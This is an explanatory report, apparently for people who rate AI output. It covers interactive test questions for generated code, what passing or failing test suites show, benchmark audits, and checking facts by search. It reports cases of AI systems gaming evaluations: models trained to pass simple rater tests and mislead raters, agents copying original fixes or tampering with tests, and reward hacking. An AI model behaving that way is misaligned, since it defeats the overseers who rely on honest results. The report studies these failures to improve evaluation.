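Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder with 15 programmers, who were PhD students or worked at Microsoft. Each participant did three tasks, each with a different assistant. The control assistant only showed five programs, four of them wrong. With the other two, the participant first answered questions about two tests, and the assistant used the answers to remove some of the programs. One of these assistants showed an expected output for the participant to accept or reject, and the other had the participant supply the output. In all three tasks,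 participants could run the code before saying which program, if any, was correct.

| | No tests | Accept or reject the output | Supply the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Mean time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Cognitive load (0–100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |

The gain in accuracy was significant when participants accepted or rejected outputs (p = 0.001) but not when they supplied them. Participants reported significantly less cognitive load with either kind of question. The differences in time were not significant, but the questions didn't seem to slow people down.

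Part of the benefit may come from having fewer programs to judge. Participants who answered the test questions correctly had three or four programs left, while control participants always saw five. But the control participants' mistakes suggest that the tests helped too. On the underscore task, two wrote their own tests but didn't find an input that exposed the bug, and others ran only the programs that looked right. The researchers also chose the tasks and tests so that a correct program was always available and each test caught at least one wrong program, which may not be true in a real session.

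A larger simulation used two benchmarks of short Python functions, with the reference solution standing in for the user. On one benchmark, a GPT-4 model's accuracy rose from 67% to 82% after the simulated user accepted or rejected one test, and to 84% after five. On the other, a much weaker model's accuracy rose from 11% to 15% after one test and to 30% after five. These are upper bounds, since the simulated user never made a mistake. The abstract reports an average gain of about 46 percentage points after five tests, but the gains in the results table average only about 33, even when the simulated user supplies corrected outputs.

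### Knowing the expected output

These methods depend on the rater knowing what a correct program would return. One of TiCoder's tasks was to find the smallest number, counting from 0, that was missing from a sorted list. For the list [1, 2, 4, 6], the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the expected output accepted it. When participants had to supply the output themselves, half answered 3, the first gap inside the list, which would have led TiCoder to remove every correct program.

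It may not always be best for a tool to propose an output, because a proposed answer can encourage over-reliance, although a blank field leaves room for the rater's own mistakes. Everyone who accepted 0 had seen a correct proposal, and Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might not have noticed if the assistant had proposed 3. People did catch some bad proposals. On the underscore task, the assistant claimed that "Hello_world" should return true, and every participant who saw this claim rejected it. The capital letter may have made that mistake easier to spot than a wrongly placed gap.

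APEL shows the outputs of different candidate programs in random order to avoid suggesting one answer. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) introduces Socrates, a system that instead uses multiple-choice questions about behavior in general terms. For example, if a table has several rows for the same user, should the program return one row per user, one per user and date, or one per original row? Socrates finds a condition under which the candidates behave differently, groups them by their behavior, and uses a language model to put the choices into plain English.

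In one study, 18 computer science students answered 88.5% of these questions correctly, but only 64.1% when they had to give the right output for a particular input. The difference was small for tables (93.8% against 86.7%) and large for searching images (92.3% against 57.8%), where students had to inspect photos and often missed or misidentified objects. Average time was similar, at 48 and 56 seconds per question.

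This is good evidence that questions about behavior can be easier, but the comparison changed the answer format as well as the type of question. Participants chose from a list in one condition and, at least for tables, typed out the answer in the other. Barnaby and colleagues did not compare Socrates with questions like APEL's, which offer a choice of concrete outputs. General questions also carry a risk because nothing formally checks the model's translation into English. If the translation describes a behavior wrongly, the rater may give a sensible answer to the wrong question.

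### When the questions fail

A well-chosen input can help the rater pick the correct program only if that program is among the candidates. In the human study of APEL, no candidate was correct for 12% of requests, and for 31% of the extra-hard ones. A rater can answer "none of the above", but APEL counts this equally against every candidate whose output was shown, so it can't change their ranking. APEL still returns the most probable candidate. A rating tool should instead treat that answer as evidence that the program under review is wrong.

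The problem is harder to notice when all the candidates share a bug. They return the same output on every input, so the information gain is always zero and the tool generates no questions. A rater might take this agreement as a sign that the program is correct. Current models would produce a correct candidate more often than Codex did, but their candidates could still all be based on the same misreading of the request.

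Candidate programs may also give the same output on every input a tool tries but differ on others. Barnaby and colleagues tested three earlier methods that choose questions from a fixed set of inputs. Even with a simulated user who never made a mistake, those methods ended with a wrong program in 14.5% of image tasks and in 22–24% of table and data-conversion tasks. Socrates, which analyzes whole classes of inputs, found a correct program in all 157 tasks. But its candidate list always included the correct program, and the programs were written in small, special-purpose languages.

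Ambiguous requests are another difficulty. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. The result could be [1, 2, 3, 4], with one copy of the 2, or [1, 3, 4], with none. A question about this list is ideal for the user who made the request, because only they know which result they wanted, but a hired rater has to guess. Some of the students in APEL's study spent too long on a request to count Kyle's friends when the database contained two students called Kyle. They could report the ambiguity in a comment box, but APEL didn't use the comments.

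Some outputs are also too hard to work out, even from a small database. APEL measures effort by the number of records, so it can produce a short table that makes the rater add 170,115 and 50,456 or average eight nine-digit numbers. Students found such questions exhausting. Zhong and colleagues suggest estimating the mental steps an answer requires and counting difficult arithmetic as more effort.

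### Successors and larger programs

Much of the work since 2024 improves the choice of questions. *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (2025) uses the same measure as APEL, but asks about differences between the candidate queries instead of showing their outputs. *PleaSQLarify* (2026) first groups those differences by how they change what the query does. In tests on deliberately ambiguous requests, this often narrowed the candidates quickly. *BeSpec* (2026) runs a varied pool of candidate programs on shared inputs and records where they agree, disagree, crash or violate predicted behavior.

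Larger programs remain a problem. Lahiri, who also worked on TiCoder, says that current results cover self-contained functions. Finding useful disagreements requires a sample of plausible programs, which is harder to produce when the code is long or involves several functions. Real software also changes stored data, depends on other systems and does several things at once, so it may have no single output for a rater to check. Developers mostly modify existing code, so the rater has to know both what should change and what should stay the same.

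Asking more questions would catch more misunderstandings but take more of the rater's time. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a survey of the field, proposes comparing a few targeted questions with approval of every test to measure how many wrong expected outputs the shorter procedure would miss.

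## What a passed or failed test suite shows

When a tool proposes tests one at a time, the rater sees what each one checks. More often, the rater sees only the overall result of a suite someone else wrote, which is green if every test passed and red if any failed. How far that result should change the rater's mind depends on how often correct programs pass the suite and how often incorrect ones do.

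### Computing the weight of a result

Suppose 60% of the programs a rater sees are correct. Correct programs pass the suite 95% of the time, and wrong ones pass 20% of the time. Out of 100 programs, 57 of the 60 correct ones pass, and so do 8 of the 40 wrong ones. A program that passes is therefore correct with a probability of 57/65, or about 88%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.60 \times 0.95}{0.60 \times 0.95 + 0.40 \times 0.20} \approx 0.88$$

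The other 35 programs fail, and only 3 of them are correct, so a failure lowers the probability to about 9%.

The suite's contribution is easier to see in odds. Before the test, the odds that a program is correct are 60 to 40, or 1.5. A pass multiplies them by 0.95/0.20, which is 4.75. A failure multiplies them by 0.05/0.80, which is 1/16, so with these rates a failure is much stronger evidence than a pass.

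The table compares this suite with two worse ones. In each case, 60% of the programs are correct.

| Suite | Correct programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | Chance of being correct after a pass | Chance of being correct after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 95% | 20% | 88% | 9% |
| Weak | 95% | 60% | 70% | 16% |
| Broken | 50% | 20% | 79% | 48% |

Weak tests let wrong code pass, so they mostly make a pass less informative, and a rater who trusts them will miss errors. With the weak suite, a pass raises the probability that the program is correct only from 60% to 70%. Broken tests reject correct code, so they mostly make a failure less informative, and a rater who trusts them will report errors that don't exist. With the broken suite, a program that fails is still about as likely to be right as wrong.

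The probability that a program which passes is correct also depends on the share of programs that were correct to begin with. If that share were 20%, a pass on the good suite would raise the probability to just 54%. All these rates are invented, and raters seldom know the real ones. To estimate them, someone has to run the suite on programs with gold labels.

### Weak tests

A test is usually weak because its inputs don't trigger the bug, as when no input to the letter-counting program contains a capital. Running a weak suite again doesn't help, because it accepts the same wrong program every time. Zhang (2026) makes this point in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* about test suites that developers use as the reward in training. A second suite with different inputs could help. If it had the same rates as the first suite and its mistakes were independent, a second pass would multiply the odds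 by 4.75 again and raise the probability from 88% to 97%. If it had the same gaps as the first, the probability would stay at 88%.

Wrong programs that pass their tests are hard to count. Zhang audited rewarded programs that had been counted as false passes and confirmed that about 48% of them were wrong. In two other families of small models, the shares were 45% and 63%. A stricter check that contradicts a passing result may therefore also need checking.

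### Broken tests and OpenAI's audits

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model receives a bug report and the project's code from before the fix. The tests come from the change that people made to fix the bug. Some of them fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, and others check that the rest of the project still works. The model doesn't receive the tests, and the problem counts as solved only if they all pass.

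OpenAI produced SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove faulty ones, but many faults remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or description of at least 59.4% of the 138 problems.

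In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the solution that the description never mentioned. One problem came from a bug report about a diagram tool that didn't read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, the name the original programmer happened to choose. A correct solution that used any other name crashed with an import error before the tests could check what it did. A rater who saw only the failed result would reject that solution without learning from the error message that the failure was about a name.

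In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the problem description didn't mention. In one case, the original change fixed three bugs in a mathematical function, but the description covered only one. Models often fixed that bug but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it picked because a strong model kept failing them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the audit did not cover the other 362. Choosing problems this way works well for finding broken tests but would rarely turn up weak ones, because a problem with weak tests is easy to pass.

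A pass on a broken test can also be suspicious. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that wasn't in the problem description. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that a later version of the software had added this parameter, so it had probably seen the release notes in training.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation after auditing its 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains how this second audit worked. An automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. These then went through two separate reviews:

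- AI agents with access to each project ran tests, read the code and studied how models had failed. After several repeats, a researcher read their summaries and made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five software engineers reviewed each task and formed their own view before looking at the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

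OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken overall. "Broken" here also covers tasks whose tests are so incomplete that an unfinished solution can pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents chose it in 4.1%. This was the largest difference between the two reviews, and it suggests that AI agents may be worse at noticing missing tests than overly strict ones.

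The best models' scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores above 70% must have passed some of them. It may have passed because the tests were incomplete, because it guessed an unstated requirement, or because it remembered the original fix, and a rater can't tell which from the score.

OpenAI conducted both audits and chose what to examine and what to count as a fault. Its models are scored on these benchmarks, so it has some reason to blame the tests. But it had built one of the benchmarks and recommended the other, so the findings were also embarrassing. *The Verification Horizon*, by Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), provides some outside support. The team built an AI judge to assess the quality of similar tasks, and found a much larger share of faulty tasks among those a model never solved than among those it usually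 solved.

### When the same model writes the code and the tests

Suppose a shop wants free delivery on orders of 50 dollars or more, but a model misreads this as more than 50 dollars and writes a program that charges for delivery on a 50-dollar order. If the model also writes a test for that case, the expected output will probably include the charge, and the program will pass.

The effect on the calculation can be large, even when each test does what its author intended. Suppose that half of all wrong programs come from misreadings like this one, which the tests repeat, so these programs always pass. The other half still pass 20% of the time. Overall, wrong programs now pass 60% of the time, so the good suite in the table performs like the weak one. After a green result, the probability that the program is correct is 70%, down from 88%.

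Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, argue that AI tools now normally generate both the code and its tests, because developers rarely write tests before asking for code. The tests are then no longer independent evidence, and the user has to check that both the tests and the code match the request. Wang and colleagues present this as an argument and did not measure how often tests repeat the code's mistakes. The extra checking is not easy, since the programmers who judged assertions missed about half of the incorrect ones.

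Tests are more independent if their author works from the request alone, without seeing the code. This protects against tests that merely describe what the program already does, but two people or two models may still misread an ambiguous request in the same way. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) used seven models to compare 17 ways of building checks into coding agents, which are AI systems that edit and run software. Its results favor independent review, but they concern the agents' performance, so they are only indirect evidence about what would help a human rater.

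### Training a model to pass the tests that raters write

A suite can also lose its value when developers train a model against it. A 2024 programming experiment by Wen and colleagues shows how this might happen to tests that raters write themselves, although later work disputes the evidence.

Wen and colleagues found that raters wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and kept to simple inputs, without large numbers or long strings. To imitate this, the researchers rewarded a model when its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem, meaning the two that the most programs had passed before training. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between raters. Under the much stricter gold label, a program counted as correct only if it passed the full suite, which averaged 34 tests.

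Ten students then judged programs that the model wrote before and after training for 250 problems. On problems that both versions got wrong, the students accepted 29.6% of the programs from before training and 47.9% of those from after it. If they had also accepted 95% of correct programs, and 60% of all programs had been correct, the chance that an accepted program was correct would have fallen from 83% to 75%.

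Raters checked the trained model's programs at least as carefully as the untrained model's. They spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more varied inputs. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the rater's first test. Afterwards, wrong programs could pass all three to five of the rater's tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones, while the untrained model's program failed at least one of the rater's tests but passed 58.3% of the official ones. The trained model's program was also harder to read, with nested loops and no helper functions, so the rater had to depend on tests.

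For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained a model with the full test suite as its reward. The model's programs became more correct, and its wrong programs misled raters far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code behind these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They concluded that major bugs may explain a significant part of the findings, because the bugs made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task. They corrected the problems in one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims. Their review also covers the experiments on long passages, so those percentages are in doubt too.

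One corrected experiment doesn't settle what the others show, but it considerably weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead raters. Whatever went wrong in training, it produced incorrect programs that passed simple tests, and raters who relied on those tests accepted many of them. The corrected experiment does less to weaken this narrower point.

More recently, the Qwen Team found that agents working on whole software projects sometimes passed tests by retrieving the original fix from the internet or interfering with the tests. On three versions of SWE-bench, agents solved 40.22% of tasks properly and 28.57% through such shortcuts, so roughly four in ten passes came from shortcuts. After the team added its task-quality judge and monitored what agents did during training, proper solutions rose to 60.53% and shortcuts fell to 0.56%. A rater could not have found these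 cases by examining the final code, since a copied fix can be correct. They matter when the rating is supposed to measure the agent's ability.

The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve. That is a broad claim to base on one developer's experience, but it identifies a real weakness in the calculation. The share of wrong programs that pass a suite depends on which wrong programs the model writes, so an estimate made with last year's model may be too low for this year's.

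### What tests leave out

Even sound tests cover only part of what people want from code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with the judgment of maintainers, who decide which changes go into an open-source project.

METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 changes written by five AI models. Nearly all had passed the tests. The maintainers reviewed them as they would in normal work, without being told whether a person or a model had written each one. For comparison, METR included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, which shows how much such decisions vary.

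METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24.2 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the changes than when tests did, or 34.9 points lower without the adjustment.

Maintainers rejected some changes because the code was verbose or ignored the project's standards. They rejected others because the change fixed the bug but broke other code, or didn't fix the bug at all. Better tests could have caught these last two errors. Verbose code is different because it can give the right output on every input.

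METR also estimated the length of task that each model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a person. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, this was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. Most tasks in the benchmark take people similar amounts of time, so the exact values are unreliable, but the difference is large.

Maintainers also reviewed a few changes that had failed the tests, and found only one issue out of 27 where the tests had rejected a valid change. This figure and OpenAI's 59.4% measure different things. OpenAI looked only at problems that its model often failed, and counted those whose tests could reject a correct solution. METR counted actual changes that deserved to pass, and an AI model's change can be wrong even where the tests are too strict. METR's sample was also small, non-random and limited to three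 projects.

The five models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Each model had only one attempt, while a human developer would normally revise the change after feedback. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, although they knew the changes had passed tests.

METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and much smaller comparison, gives more detail about what was missing. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, and its success rate was 38% according to tests written by the projects' developers. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its changes and found none that a project could have used as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed all the developers' tests. All four needed more tests of their own, three had missing or inadequate documentation,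 three had formatting or similar problems, and one had a fault in its main function. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair a change that had passed, compared with the average of 1.3 hours the original developers had taken to do the tasks from scratch.

Poor documentation and formatting were about as common in the 11 changes that had failed the tests. With so few cases, this is only a hint, but it makes sense because a test that checks a function's output can't detect a missing manual page. A rater judging overall quality should treat a pass as evidence about one part of that quality and assess the rest separately.

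### What to ask for beside a green result

A rater can learn much more from a green result if the tool also shows:

- The inputs and expected outputs, next to the original request. The rater can then look for requirements that no test covers, and for expected outputs that contradict the request. The Qwen Team found tests that treated a typing error in the original code as the correct output.
- Who wrote the tests, and whether they had seen the code. If the same model wrote both, the rater should give the result less weight and work out a few expected outputs from the request alone.
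- The result of the same tests on code that ought to fail. The Qwen Team's own procedure accepts a suite only if it fails on the project before the fix and passes afterwards. A suite that is green in both cases says nothing about the fix. This check can't establish that the tests match the request, though, since a test for an unrelated feature could also fail before a change and pass after it.
- A record of the run, including how many tests ran, which ones the system skipped, and whether the agent changed the tests or looked up the answer.
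- Results on inputs that the model's developers did not use in training. If raters supply these themselves, they should go beyond the two or three simplest cases and try a tie, an empty list or a very large number.

Comparing the tests with the request is the hardest of these jobs to automate. When the Qwen Team gave its AI judge the correct fix, the judge's F1 score was 91 out of 100 for deciding whether a task's instructions were clear, but only 81 for deciding whether the tests matched them. An F1 score combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of true cases it finds. If a rater has time to inspect only one thing after the tests pass, the expected outputs are probably the best choice, because they can reveal a gap in the tests, an unreasonable requirement or a misreading of the request that the tests and code share.

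## Searching for sources to check factual claims

A rater can often check a factual answer by finding a source that confirms or contradicts it. This takes more judgment than reading a test result, because the rater has to decide what to look up, which pages to trust and whether a page settles the point.

### Checking one sentence

Suppose a model writes, "The Hector, the first sailing ship to reach Nova Scotia, landed at Pictou on 15 September 1773 with nearly 200 Scottish settlers." The sentence is invented, but its details come from examples given by Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. Checking it takes six steps:

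1. Split the sentence into claims that make sense on their own. The first is that the Hector was the first sailing ship to reach Nova Scotia, the second that it landed at Pictou on that date, and the third that it carried nearly 200 Scottish settlers. A rater could easily overlook the first claim, which the sentence makes only in passing. Claims can also lose their context, and nobody can look up "it carried nearly 200 settlers" without knowing which ship "it" was.
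2. Write a query for each claim. "Hector Pictou 1773" works for the date and the settlers. It works badly for the claim about the first ship, because it brings up pages about the Hector, while the best evidence against the claim is on pages about earlier ships.
3. Choose sources. A page that celebrates the ship may exaggerate its importance. Several pages that copied the same account are really one source.
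4. Quote the relevant passage. One page gives the same date and number of settlers, and adds that people regard the landing as "one of the earliest arrivals of Scottish settlers to Canada". If the rater copies only "one of the earliest arrivals", the ship seems more of a pioneer than it was.
5. Decide whether the passage supports each claim. It supports the date and the number. It doesn't support the claim about the first ship, but that doesn't make the claim false. A search for earlier settlements would show that it is, because British settlers came by sea to found Halifax, also in Nova Scotia, in 1749.
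6. Combine the results. Two of the three claims are right, but the sentence as a whole is wrong.

The last step requires choosing a rule. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict one that labels a whole sentence inconclusive or contradicted if any part of it is. Scoring the share of correct claims is more lenient, but many correct but trivial claims can hide a serious error. One remedy is to have annotators label each claim's importance as well as its factuality, as *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) does.

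Small error rates add up over these steps. Suppose the rater has a 95% chance of splitting the sentence correctly and a 95% chance of getting each of the next four steps right for each claim. That makes 13 chances to go wrong. If the mistakes are independent, the probability of making none is $0.95^{13} \approx 0.51$. Some mistakes wouldn't change the verdict, so the final rating would be right more often than that, but the calculation covers only one sentence of the response.

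### What the raters of WebGPT and GopherCite saw

In two early systems, the model found and quoted the sources, and the rater judged the result. One of them, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web, save passages, and write an answer that cited them. Raters saw a question and two answers with their references. They rated how trustworthy the references were, marked how well supported and how relevant each claim was, and then compared the answers. A comparison took about 10 minutes on average.

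Nakano and colleagues did not require raters to do their own research, which they thought would be difficult and subjective. Raters only had to decide whether each claim was common knowledge or supported by a reliable reference. Even so, they agreed with each other on the final comparison only 73% of the time, and with the researchers 74% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one person chose a tie and the other had a preference.

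For most of the project, the researchers required raters to complete every part of the procedure in 10% of tasks and only the final comparison in the rest. Towards the end, they removed the option to flag a bad question, because they felt raters were overusing it, and made raters compare the two answers for unsupported information and coherence every time. Training used only the final comparison. Having the reward model also predict some of the other marks didn't significantly improve its accuracy, so any benefit of the claim-by-claim work had to come through better final ratings.

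GopherCite, the DeepMind system that Menick and colleagues built, gave the rater less to read. Each answer came with the title of one page and one quote from it. The system could produce only quotes that matched the source word for word, so the rater didn't have to check for made-up ones. Raters didn't see the page's address and were told not to use Google or any other outside tool. They were also told to assume that Wikipedia is always correct, which removed the step of choosing a source.

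Raters marked an answer "plausible" if it was a reasonable reply, and "supported" if the quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. Judging support takes some care. For example, GopherCite was asked when the pubs ran dry in the poem "9-3". It gave an exact date in 1977 and quoted the lines about the pubs, which contain no date. Raters correctly marked the answer as plausible but unsupported. However, these raters had been selected, and only 24 of the 100 candidates in the first round agreed with the researchers often enough to qualify.

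Showing a quote without an opinion on it is a form of evidence-only assistance. *Human-AI Complementarity* later compared evidence-only assistance with showing both the evidence and an AI verdict.

Both teams also compared their systems with popular answers from Reddit. For this comparison, Nakano and colleagues removed WebGPT's references, hired new raters and told them to use a search engine for any claim that wasn't obvious. These raters preferred WebGPT's answers 69% of the time. Menick and colleagues merged GopherCite's answer and quote into one text and stopped asking raters whether the answer was supported. Their raters still couldn't search, but they could consider how reliable a link looked. They preferred the best version of GopherCite 42.9% of the time. The questions and formats differed too much for these results to show what searching contributed. Nakano and colleagues trusted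 a comparison where both answers had references more, because checking facts often requires expertise even with a search engine.

### A supported claim can be false

Judging support is easier than judging truth, but the answers can differ. Menick and colleagues give examples of all four combinations:

| Claim | Evidence | Supported? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People use all of their brain | An article debunking the myth that we use only 10% | Yes | Yes |
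| Drinking Red Bull gives you wings | A page that quotes the company's slogan | Yes | No |
| No US president was ever an AI researcher | No short passage would be enough | No | Yes |
| The lines on your palm mean you are a heartless pig | A joke article about palm reading | No | No |

GopherCite gave the Red Bull answer to a question from TruthfulQA, a benchmark designed to draw out common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers on this benchmark both plausible and supported. Other raters judged the same answers without the quotes, using lists of trusted correct and incorrect answers, and found 22.2% truthful and informative.

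Part of this gap comes from TruthfulQA's literal standard. The raters' comments suggest that they knew Red Bull doesn't give anyone wings and marked the answer as supported anyway. The format also makes such answers more likely, because GopherCite has to quote something and there may be no page stating that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings.

Cherry-picked evidence is a more serious problem, because the rater may have no way to notice it. A model can accurately quote a respectable study and leave out several others that failed to replicate it. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure rewards a model for choosing references that raters will find convincing, even if they don't represent the evidence fairly. They also found that WebGPT tended to accept the assumptions in a question. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish leads to success, it relied on an unreliable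 source to answer that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Both teams suggest having a second model look for evidence against the claim. A rater can do a simple version of this by running one search for such evidence.

Huang and colleagues check claims in AI-written research reports against the wider literature rather than the reports' own citations. They argue that a cited paper may be out of date or in dispute, and that a claim that combines several papers may have no citation at all.

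A rating form can record faithfulness and truth separately. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) labels each claim for whether it is faithful to the text the model retrieved, and again as true, false or unverifiable. A false claim that is unfaithful suggests that the model misread or ignored the retrieved text, while a false claim that is faithful means the text itself was wrong.

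### Automatic checkers since SAFE

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, automates the whole procedure. A language model splits an answer into individual facts, sends five Google queries for each one, considers the top three results and decides whether they support the fact. Wei and colleagues reported that SAFE could outperform non-expert human annotators.

Such a comparison depends on who settles the disputes, because the annotators' labels aren't a perfect standard. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), which introduces a rival checker called BAFE, reports that its three student annotators all agreed on 685 facts. The researchers then reviewed 50 of the cases where the students had disagreed and attributed 24% of them to annotation errors, so most had some other cause.

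In an example from the same paper, SAFE wrongly labeled a fact about the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla as unsupported because it relied on isolated snippets from the search results. BAFE used Wikipedia and labeled it correctly. A human rater who reads the search results without opening any of the links could make the same mistake as SAFE.

Two papers also criticize how SAFE splits answers into claims. In *VERISCORE* (2024), three annotators each compared SAFE's claims with VERISCORE's on 120 samples. They preferred SAFE's in only 26 of the 360 judgments, and were hesitant in 19 of those. *VeriFact* (2025) selected answers from which SAFE had often extracted incomplete facts or missed some altogether, and had people add the missing context and facts by hand. Because of this selection, the answers show what kinds of mistakes SAFE makes but not how often. Both papers come from developers of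 competing methods, though splitting errors are easy to confirm by reading the claims.

Newer checkers read more and search more flexibly. Huang and colleagues' checker first reads the whole report for context. It then searches for relevant documents, summarizes them, and asks follow-up questions about details the summaries left out. If the evidence is still insufficient, it searches again. On their benchmark of claims from research reports, it was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE. The difference may be smaller elsewhere, because Huang's team built the benchmark and SAFE was designed for simpler facts.

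*EAVer* (2026) addresses the inefficiency of checking each claim separately. It trains a single model to group related claims, decide when to search again and reuse evidence. For the sentence about the Hector, one page could settle both the date and the number of settlers. When the model reuses evidence, one bad page can lead to several wrong verdicts.

AI judges can also use search. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), judges with external checking tools often became better at comparing long factual answers, and they agreed with the gold labels more often than human annotators did. The paper suggests that the annotators may have suffered from fatigue and time limits, and cites earlier evidence that an answer's confident tone can affect how many errors people notice. However, changing only the prompt and the way the researchers extracted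 the verdict raised GPT-4o's agreement from 63% to 78% without search, so a tool that seems to help a poorly prompted judge may add much less to a well-prompted one.

### What happens when people search

GPQA, which Rein and colleagues released in 2023, tests how well people without expertise can answer specialist questions using search. Specialists wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry to be "Google-proof". According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled people from outside the relevant field spent an average of more than 30 minutes with unrestricted web access and answered 34% correctly. People who had or were working toward a PhD in the field scored 65%, or 74% excluding questions where they later recognized flaws.

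Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. If the non-experts guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, their score of 34% means they knew only about 12% of the answers. Half an hour is also much longer than most raters can spend on one claim. The result shows that more searching can't always make up for missing knowledge, but GPQA's questions are deliberately hard, so it isn't an estimate of how often search fails on ordinary claims.

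Search can also make people more likely to believe something false. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged popular news articles. Because most of the articles were a day or two old, six professional fact-checkers judged them at the same time as the participants, and the researchers used the fact-checkers' most common verdict as the gold label. The table shows how much searching changed the percentage of people who rated an article as true.

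| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups, with and without encouragement to search | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
| 2. Same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3. Same people before and after, 3–6 months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. Same people before and after, articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
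| 5. Separate groups, one required to use Google | +10.7 | +15 |

In the second experiment, 17.6% of the people who had correctly rejected a false article changed their verdict to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly accepted one changed theirs to false. People might change their answers just because someone asks them twice, so the first and fifth experiments, which randomly assigned people to groups, are better evidence that searching was the cause.

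In the first experiment, searching made people more willing to accept both true and false articles. Suppose it had the same effect on a rater judging 100 claims, 60 of them true. The rater would correctly accept about four more true claims and wrongly accept about two more false ones, a small improvement overall. If only 30 of the claims were true, the rater would accept about two more true ones and four more false ones, and would do better not to search. News articles differ from the claims in AI output, so these numbers are only an illustration, but raters clearly can't assume that searching will make them more accurate.

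Poor search results probably explain much of the harm. In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded what Google returned. Of the people who searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site, compared with 15% for true articles. Belief in false articles rose among people for whom at least 10% of the links came from unreliable news sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable sites. Aslett and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish cause, because people chose their own queries, and those who got bad results may have differed in other ways.

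The wording of a query greatly affected how often it returned unreliable sites. When people pasted in the headline or address of a false article, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% for other queries. Excluding the article itself, the figures were still 57% and 18%. One headline claimed that the U.S. faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches that used that phrase, 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of those that used "famine" without "engineered" did. Reliable outlets had no reason to use the phrase, so it led people to other sites making the same claim.

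A rater who pastes a model's sentence into a search engine could get unreliable results if the model picked up its wording from an unreliable page. It is safer to search for the underlying question in neutral words, such as "food supply this winter".

### Which claims a search can settle

Search works best when a reliable source states the answer directly and the rater can recognize it. For example, a rater needs no special knowledge of history to find the date of the Hector's landing on a trustworthy page and compare it with the model's answer.

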